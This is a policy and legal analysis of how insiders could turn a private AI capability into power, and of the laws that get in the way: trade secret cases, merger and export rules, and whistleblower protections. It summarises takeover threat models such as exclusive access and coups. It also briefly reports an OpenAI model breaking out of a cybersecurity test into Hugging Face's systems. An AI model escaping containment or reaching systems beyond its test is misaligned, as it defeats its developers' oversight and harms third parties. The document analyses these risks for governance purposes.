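# Legal and contractual constraints on turning a private AI capability into power

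## How an AI advantage could become power, and where law stands in the way

A private AI capability is an AI capability that only one company or group has, usually because the model behind it is unreleased. Examples would be a model that finds software flaws no rival can find, or one that speeds up research more than anything on sale. To gain power from such a capability, its holder has to turn it into money, companies, infrastructure or political influence, which means dealing with employees, investors, banks, regulators and voters. Nearly all of those dealings fall under some law or contract.

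Most of that law is not specific to AI. It includes trade secret, company and securities law, merger review, export control and campaign finance, and legislators wrote much of it with banks, railways and arms makers in mind. Whether it can restrain a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), or a handful of people inside one, depends on procedural details such as who has the right to sue and how long a review takes.

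### Why insiders get there first

Insiders are the founders, directors, executives and employees who have access to a developer's unreleased models or secrets. They get new capabilities first because a developer's staff test and use a finished model well before the company sells access to it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this in-house use internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

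METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a more recent case. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks with the internal data and staff of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They found three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff were already using them. Those who worked with the strongest model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but that number is weak evidence because it comes from informal polls and interviews.

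A developer can have a private capability even when it sells the model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors), the blogger thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that developers run their models with something like 10,000 times the computing power an ordinary customer uses. That figure is rough, but the same model does more for someone who can run it longer and in more copies.

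Stix and colleagues distinguish between models open to the whole company, to selected teams, and to the leadership alone, and they expect the least accountability when only the leadership has access. Developers have good reasons to restrict access, since a model that is good at breaking into computers is safer with fifty users than with fifty million. But restricting access to keep the model from criminals also leaves its capabilities with a small group that someone has chosen.

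### The exclusive-access argument

The fullest statement of where this could lead is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They count "exclusive access" as one of three ways in which advanced AI could let a small group seize a state. (The other two concern AI systems that obey one leader, openly or in secret.)

Their argument starts from AI that is better than the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They expect access to such AI to narrow, though they grant that rival groups could keep each other in check if everyone had it. Among companies, the cost of training drives out smaller competitors, a government may combine development into a single project, and the first developer to automate its own research may get far ahead of the rest. Within a company, executives can demand unrestricted use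 for themselves, while automation replaces the researchers who used to need access to do their jobs. The few people who still have access could hide what their AI can do, because in April 2025 no rule required developers to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally.

Davidson and his co-authors' argument depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, and they note "broad disagreement" over whether and when it will arrive. They also think that countermeasures begun early, such as outside audits and sharing capabilities among several independent parties, could reduce the risk to very low levels, though they concede that a determined leader might remove some of them.

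Whether an AI lead becomes power depends largely on whether the lead lasts. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that its use of AI in research probably accounted for most of the gain. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This gives some support to the idea that a lead compounds, but less than it appears to, because METR studied only one company. If Anthropic's rivals are speeding up equally, nobody's lead in months grows, although each month then represents more capability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an account of the company's own measurements from November 2026, still describes humans as central to the work. The people most alarmed by such findings are a small group whose premises remain hotly contested, according to Mother Jones'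 *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

The legal question doesn't depend on AI reaching superhuman strategy. A much smaller edge, in coding or research, could be enough to make a great deal of money, and most of the law begins to apply when a company does that. In one of Forethought's own scenarios, a company takes this commercial route by automating its research and then its workforce, raising trillions of dollars, and building factories and robots. By the time the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive can order the robots to build an army of drones. The competition law in this scenario may be sound, but the government uses it too late.

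### From capability to control

Between having a model and having power lie several steps, and a different body of law meets the holder at each.

| Step | What the holder needs | Law that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model, or take it | Control of the developer, or a copy of the model | Trade secret law, employment contracts, company and charity law |
| Earn money with it | Computing power, customers, markets to trade in | Cloud and investor contracts, insider trading law |
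| Hold the money | Banks, and companies to own it through | Ownership registers, money-laundering rules, sanctions |
| Buy companies | Willing sellers | Merger review |
| Enter licensed industries | Permits for power, spectrum, banking or defence work | Licensing, and a regulator's consent to a new controlling owner |
| Gain political influence | Candidates, officials, voters | Campaign finance law |

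"Take it" belongs in the first row because a model is a file of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run it. An employee with a copy and a founder with a majority of the votes can therefore gain the same capability, but trade secret law applies to the employee and company law to the founder.

The steps need not come in order. A founder who already owns a rocket company or a bank has its licences and starts partway through. Political influence may come early, and it affects the other steps most, since an official who owes something to a developer may also have a say over its mergers and permits. Some government powers apply at every step in the table. Export controls can stop a model or chip from leaving the country, whatever its owner intends to do with it, and a government can use its emergency and procurement powers on a company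 at any point.

### Before, during and after

These laws differ in when they apply. Some require advance approval, meaning a person must get permission or wait out a review before acting, as when a homeowner needs a building permit to add a storey. Others impose a continuing duty, which applies all the time. A restaurant, for example, must keep its kitchen clean even on days when no inspector comes. The rest rely on after-the-fact liability, meaning penalties and court orders that follow only after someone has done the act and someone else has discovered it, as when a driver is fined because a camera recorded them running a red light.

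The difference determines who bears the burden of delay. An applicant has to wait while an agency takes a year over a permit, but a defendant can carry on during a year-long lawsuit, and keep what the act has brought, unless a judge orders a halt. A continuing duty has a different weakness, because outsiders usually can't see breaches. Someone in the company has to report them, or someone from outside has to be given access.

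Liability also depends on the defendant staying within the reach of the courts. In the usual economic model, a penalty F imposed with probability p deters an act that gains the actor G only if pF > G. F cannot exceed what a court can collect, while G may be the value of most of an industry if the actor's AI capability is growing quickly. This is the main reason to expect advance approval to restrain such an actor more than fines do. That is only a presumption, though, and an approval requirement does not restrain anyone if the agency grants every application.

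### What decides whether a rule holds

How effective each of these rules is depends on what triggers it, who can enforce it, how it can be avoided or waived, and how long enforcement takes.

The thresholds that trigger legal duties for AI developers can become outdated. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather tie the duty to the company, for instance to its yearly spending on AI research, which is harder to get around than a property of one model. A rule's wording can also leave its scope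 unclear. If it applies when a company "deploys" a model, it may or may not cover a model that only the company's own staff use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and concluded that most could be read to cover such internal use, though no developer has to accept that reading until a court or an agency adopts it.

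An enforcer may be a federal agency, a state attorney general, a shareholder or the other party to a contract, and each can act only on what it can see. METR's access to Anthropic was unusually deep, yet Anthropic kept the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said the details would help others go faster. Companies grant this kind of access at their discretion, and Mother Jones describes audit requirements as only slowly taking shape in state laws, in agreements with the White House and in Congress. Anthropic's own safety policy also sets a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years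 of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the company said in August that it had not reached this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read the November report and thought it had, and no outside body has the job of settling the disagreement.

Geography narrows the list of enforcers further. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, so most of the cases that test these laws are American, from the prosecution of Linwei Ding to OpenAI's restructuring and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. The main exceptions involve money or machines crossing borders, as with ownership registers, sanctions, and the move of companies and computing to places such as Singapore. China is the most likely future exception. Forethought placed the United States at the frontier in 2025 and thought that China might one day take its place.

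Some ways of avoiding legal and contractual constraints are ordinary and lawful. The other party to a contract can waive its rights, and an agency can grant an exemption. Jurisdiction shopping means choosing to incorporate, locate or sue where the law is more favorable. In regulatory capture, a regulator comes to serve the industry or person it should restrain, so the rule remains on the books but no longer restrains them. A developer may also act faster than its regulator can respond. Stix and colleagues take this possibility seriously because AI systems could soon make many of a company's decisions.

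### How fast the other side moves

The effect of a legal delay depends on how much AI changes while it lasts. The usual measure of that change is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, counted in the time a human would need, that an AI system completes with 50 per cent probability. On METR's chart that length had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which appeared as METR updated the chart in November. If that pace holds, the horizon after m months is 2^(m/4) times what it was. It would grow by about a fifth during a one-month waiting period, eightfold during a one-year review and 512-fold during a three-year lawsuit, though the last figure should not be taken literally.

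A LessWrong contributor, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human completion times behind METR's chart and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of two or more. It is less clear how much progress a doubling represents. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

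The harder objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that the real tasks AI can handle are much shorter than the chart suggests and that, at 80 per cent success, their length has been growing far more slowly. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check at lower success rates. In March 2026 its agents succeeded at an estimated 23 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they succeeded at 35 per cent of tasks twice that long. So at a fixed success rate, the task length they could handle at least doubled in seven months. Doubling every four months would have made it about 3.4 times as long. Over a one-year legal delay, task length would grow a little more than threefold if it doubled every seven months and eightfold if it doubled every four.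 Both rates are for work that someone can check. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

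## Employees who take AI secrets: the Linwei Ding prosecution and xAI's suit against OpenAI

When an employee copies an employer's AI capability for his own use, American law treats the copying mainly as trade secret theft. Federal law defines a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect, and that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means. The weights of an unreleased model, training code and the designs of the machines used for training all fit this definition. The owner doesn't have to register the secret, and anyone who learns it in confidence must keep it until it becomes public.

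The prosecution of Linwei Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019, has tested this law further than any other AI case.

### What Ding copied, and how Google noticed

Ding worked on the software that runs Google's supercomputing data centres, where the company trains its models. His job gave him permission to open confidential files about them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). From May 2022 to May 2023 he copied text from those files into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

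The charges covered seven categories of trade secrets, including the designs of Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, and a custom network card. These secrets would have helped someone build computing infrastructure for training AI, but they did not include a trained model, whose weights could be turned into power faster.

A few weeks after the uploads began, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for training large models. He did not tell Google about the offer or his company.

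Google logged file transfers and compared where employees badged in with where they logged on. While Ding was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days. Google noticed an upload Ding made from China on 2 December, and an investigator questioned him. Ding said he wanted evidence of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the more than a thousand files he had already taken. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024.

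On 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Google told the FBI within days, according to The Wire China, and on 6 January, the day before his flight, agents broke down his door and confiscated his passport.

Ding's copying went unnoticed for nineteen months, although Google's own logs contained the evidence. Google found out only because he had advertised himself to investors. The government searched his house within eight days of that discovery, so it can move quickly once an owner knows what to complain about. If Google had found out two days later, Ding might have been out of reach.

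### Theft and espionage

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes. Both require that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received a trade secret without authorisation, and they differ mainly in what he must have intended.

| | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended benefit | To anyone other than the owner | To a foreign government, or a body or agent of one (knowing that it will benefit is enough) |
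| Other elements | The defendant intends or knows that the owner will be harmed, and the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | None of these |
| Maximum for a person, per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |
| Maximum for an organisation, per count | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

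Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial in San Francisco, a jury convicted him on all fourteen. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the verdict in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* as the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The espionage convictions stood for less than seven months.

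Ding's lawyers had argued early on that section 1831 could not apply because no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this because the text contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reported. The charges failed because the government had told the jury that the theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023, while its evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the autumn of 2023. Prosecutors pointed out that he had downloaded the files again that December, but Chhabria replied that they had never presented that download to the jury as the theft. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

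Economic espionage charges under section 1831 can still succeed on other facts. In 2024 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, upheld Xiaoqing Zheng's conviction for conspiring to commit economic espionage. But the Ding ruling makes section 1831 hard to use against an insider who takes secrets first and looks for a state customer afterwards, which is a natural order for anyone who mainly wants to get rich.

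The theft counts survived Ding's bid for acquittal and a new trial. His lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). That is no defence under section 1832, because copying the files with the required intent is enough for the crime. In June Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

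The seven theft counts carried a combined maximum of 70 years. Prosecutors asked for 70 months, according to the Vietnamese news report Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. On 1 September 2026 Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" and imposed a year less one day, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution, as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* recounts. (Mint gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500.)

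Much of the gap between 70 years and one comes from the federal sentencing guidelines, which tie the punishment for theft largely to the money the victim lost or the thief intended it to lose. A company still has its files after someone copies them. Ding's lawyers sought a range of zero to six months, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Chhabria thought that range slightly too lenient. The guidelines therefore produce short sentences when investigators recover a secret before anyone exploits it. Once someone has exploited it, the loss may be enormous and the thief may have the money to stay abroad.

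Ding's sentence is in line with others. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*, an engineer who took files from Broadcom, a chip company, got eight months. Ding's lawyers said that his career was also over and that he might have to leave the United States. These consequences are probably enough to deter most engineers, but not someone who expects to make billions.

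Both sides have appealed. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, three related Chinese companies and MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had funded Zhisuan, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Zhisuan was already defunct by the time of sentencing, so in practice the sanctions burden its backers.

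### Suing the company that hires the employee

Prosecutors decide whether to bring a criminal case, but the owner of a trade secret can itself sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Elon Musk's AI company xAI did so in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its chatbot Grok, when they left for OpenAI.

The suit came to centre on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer whom xAI also sued separately. xAI accused him of taking its secrets as he prepared to join OpenAI, and of revealing some of them in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

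To win against Li, xAI needed to show that he had taken or disclosed a secret without consent, but its case against OpenAI was harder to prove. A hiring company is liable if it acquires a secret when it knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means, or if it uses or discloses such a secret. Improper means include persuading a person to break a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. Sarah Tishler, a trade secret litigator quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, said xAI had to show that OpenAI had received and used the secrets. The statute is a little less strict, because knowing acquisition can be enough, but xAI met neither test.

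Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's first complaint on 24 February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She let xAI amend the complaint, and xAI then argued that OpenAI had induced Li to give up secrets.

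On 15 June she dismissed that version too. She reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She also found that xAI had not shown that Li's presentation disclosed any of its secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have disclosed any, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). She dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the same claim again, because she thought another attempt would be "futile".

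Lin ruled that xAI had not alleged enough facts for its case to proceed. She did not decide whether OpenAI had any xAI secrets. In American courts a plaintiff usually gets the other side's documents only after its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, so xAI had to describe what happened in OpenAI's recruiting without access to OpenAI's records. The rule spares companies from having to open their files whenever a rival loses staff, but it also means that a developer without a leaked message or a witness may never learn whether its secret reached a competitor.

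If xAI had survived the motion, it would still have had to prove that OpenAI used what Li knew. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* asks how it could have done so. An expert can look for a stolen chip design by comparing two chips, but a training method leaves no such obvious trace in the finished model, and a rival's researchers may have found the same method themselves.

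### What a successful owner can get

An owner who proves its case can get a court order against further use, and damages for its own losses plus any additional gains the defendant made. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the judge can add up to twice the damages and the owner's legal fees. The Act also gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime.

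These remedies can be large, but they come slowly. In 2018 three engineers left Comet, which makes power equipment for chip factories, for its competitor XP Power, allegedly with thousands of documents. Comet won $40 million, a permanent injunction and more than $17 million in fees. In July 2026 an appeals court threw out the verdict, and the companies now face a new trial. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Reverses $40 Million Trade Secret Verdict*, the court did so because the trial judge had made XP prove that the information was easy to obtain, when federal law requires the trade secret's owner to prove that it was not.

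In "extraordinary circumstances" the Act also lets a judge order federal marshals to seize property, such as a hard drive, without warning the person who holds it. The secret's owner must show, among other things, that this person has the secret, would evade an ordinary court order, and would hide or destroy the property if warned. The judge must then hold a hearing within seven days, and an owner who obtains a wrongful seizure is liable for damages. The speed of this procedure suits stolen weights, which can be copied in minutes, but marshals can seize only what the owner can find, and they cannot reach a copy on a server abroad.

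In much of the United States, an employer can try to stop people leaving for rivals with a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce nearly all such promises since 1872, and since 2024 has forbidden employers to put them in contracts. The main exception is for people who sell a business. A company may still ban outside work during the job, as Google's contract with Ding did. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge also cannot bar someone from a new job merely because of what they know.

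OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, which voids most employee non-compete agreements, so an engineer can leave one of them and join another within days, taking everything he remembers but no files. This makes it harder for one developer to keep a capability private, at least where the capability depends on know-how, but it doesn't spread model weights, because nobody can memorise them.

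### An engineer and an executive with the same model

Prosecutors did not charge Ding with a computer crime, probably because he had permission to open the files. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or "exceed authorized access" to obtain information. For years courts disagreed about whether the second phrase covered an employee who opened permitted files for a forbidden purpose.

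The Supreme Court settled most of this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was entitled to search for police work. The justices held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access. A person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to him, whatever his motive. The majority feared that the government's reading might make a criminal of an employee who read the news on a work computer. The Court left open whether a written policy can put a file off limits or whether it takes a technical barrier such as a password.

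Suppose Ana, an engineer, and Ben, an executive, work for the same developer and are both allowed to log in to an unreleased model. Ana copies the weights to a drive at home, intending to start a company. Ben copies nothing, but he runs the model on the developer's computers to design products for a business he owns.

If Ana's job let her open the folder that held the weights, *Van Buren* protects her from the hacking law. Section 1832 still fits her conduct closely, because she copied a secret without permission for her own benefit, knowing this would harm its owner. The developer could sue her and ask a court to seize the drive. If she sent the weights abroad, export rules might also apply.

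*Van Buren* protects Ben for the same reason. But Section 1832 fits his conduct poorly, because prosecutors would have to make the novel argument that he "appropriated" the secret by running a model that never left the building, and that he knew this would injure the company. A civil claim looks stronger, since the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers the use of a secret by someone who had a duty to limit that use. Google's contract with Ding banned any use of its confidential information except for Google's benefit, and Ben may well have signed something similar. But only the secret's owner can sue under the Act, and the owner is the company Ben helps to run.

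### Whether the law reaches the people at the top

Ben's case suggests that trade secret law protects a company against its staff but does little against the people who run it. Senior rank alone is not a defence, however. Anthony Levandowski, a leader of Google's self-driving car project who later became an Uber executive, took thousands of files when he left Google and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence. Peter Williams, an executive at the defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of trade secret theft, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026).

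Both men acted against companies that others controlled. Every claim described here requires that the owner did not consent, and a company consents through its directors and officers. A founder who controls the board can therefore approve his own private use of a model, or license the model to another company he owns, and then there may be no theft to prosecute. Approving such a deal may breach his fiduciary duty to the company and its other owners, but that is a matter for company law, which gives different people the right to sue.

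Prosecutors can bring a case under section 1832 without the company's permission, but in practice they need its help. In Ding's case, Google supplied the logs, the badge footage and the tip to the FBI, and the prosecution had to prove that Google had taken reasonable measures to guard its secrets. A company controlled by the suspect would have little reason to provide any of this, though an employee might do so against its wishes.

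## Employees who warn: OpenAI's exit agreements and whistleblower law

An employee who reports that an AI developer's leaders are misusing its private capability relies on two kinds of law. One limits the contracts a company can use to buy employees' silence, and the other punishes employers who retaliate against staff for reporting. Both came under scrutiny in 2024, when the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements became public.

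### The 2024 exit agreements

AI researchers receive much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that vests (becomes the employee's own) over several years. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, according to a report by Vox's Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024).

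Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign although he stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reports that after Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed and that he hadn't known about it. The publicity led OpenAI to act before any court or regulator did. On 23 May 2024, six days after Piper's report, it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released most of them from the non-disparagement promise, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) confirmed.

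In July anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, alleging that the company had made staff waive federal rights, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). Republican Senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling reports to regulators. The SEC investigates in private, so outsiders usually learn what became of a complaint only if it leads to a case.

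### What the law protected in 2024

The whistleblowers went to the SEC because of its Rule 21F-17, which dates from the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The rule forbids anyone to obstruct reports to the SEC of possible securities law violations, for instance by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones. Sayidali and colleagues explain that imposing a silencing agreement breaks the rule even if it silences no one. This matters because employees often don't know which clauses a court would refuse to enforce. The SEC brought a record number of these cases in its 2024 fiscal year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty.

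However, a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous can use the rule only by tying the danger to securities law, for example by alleging that the company misled its investors about safety.

Two federal statutes on financial fraud add protection against retaliation. The main whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers people who work for listed companies, and OpenAI was not listed. According to Whistleblower Network News, the whistleblowers' lawyers cited another section, which makes it a crime to retaliate against anyone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets employees sue over retaliation and pays them a share of large penalties. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018, its protection against retaliation has covered only people who report to the SEC, so an employee fired after complaining only to a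 manager can't use it.

California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects a much wider range of reports. It forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a breach of a statute, rule or regulation. She may report it to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with the power to investigate. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that the section does not cover contractors, although developers often use them to test models for safety.

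An employee who reports wrongdoing may have to reveal trade secrets, and could then face the same claims as an engineer who steals them. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), protects her from civil and criminal claims if she discloses the secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers filing the secret in court under seal. An employer that leaves notice of this immunity out of its confidentiality agreements can't collect extra damages or legal fees from the employee. The immunity doesn't excuse unlawful access to the files. It also doesn't stop the company from firing her, so she still needs section 1102.5 or a similar law.

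### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated" (quoted by LawAI).

Sayidali and colleagues use the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 to illustrate the problem. An OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached another company's systems. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body, because running a badly contained test may not have been illegal. A federal official would have had a better claim, because the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most civil servants who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health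 or safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

Protecting employees who warn of specific dangers, as well as those who report legal violations, seems better suited to an industry whose rules lag behind its products. The case for protecting only reports of violations is that employers can tell roughly what a violation is, whereas employees may see danger in any product decision they dislike, and companies have a legitimate interest in keeping secrets. But federal agencies have worked under the wider standard for decades.

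### What California added

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest obligations on "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to LawAI, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold in January 2026, and only OpenAI was publicly known to have passed both.

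The Act helps whistleblowers in two ways. First, it creates new duties, and any employee can report a breach of them under section 1102.5. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and may not make materially false statements about that risk. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

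Second, it protects some reports of dangers that break no law. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may make them. LawAI thinks that a court could read this to include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger that results from a "catastrophic risk". This means a material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, because a model

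- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, or
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell her each month what they have done about her report. Directors and officers must receive a summary every quarter, though Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that this does not apply to any she accuses.

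If the company retaliates, the employee can sue for damages, a court order and her legal fees. Once she shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. State penalties are a weaker deterrent. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) mentions fines of up to $1 million, but LawAI puts the fine for whistleblower violations at $10,000. The lower figure is probably right, because the million-dollar penalty is for breaching the Act's transparency duties, while the whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code.

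SB 53 also bars contracts that prevent covered employees from making these reports. But it protects reports to authorities and colleagues, not public criticism, so a developer could probably still ask departing staff for a non-disparagement promise, as long as it left them free to go to the government.

### Europe, other states and Congress

From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The directive covers contractors and shareholders, and it protects relatives from retaliation. LawAI regrets that SB 53 doesn't protect relatives, since spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. The directive can also protect a person who goes to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act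 on an earlier report. Its main limits are that it covers only breaches of EU law and that most researchers at American developers work outside the EU.

New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315 respectively. Both states' general whistleblower laws protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. For a warning about a danger that breaks no law, this protection matters more than California's threshold of 50 casualties. Once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, employees in New York will also be able to report breaches of its duties as violations of law.

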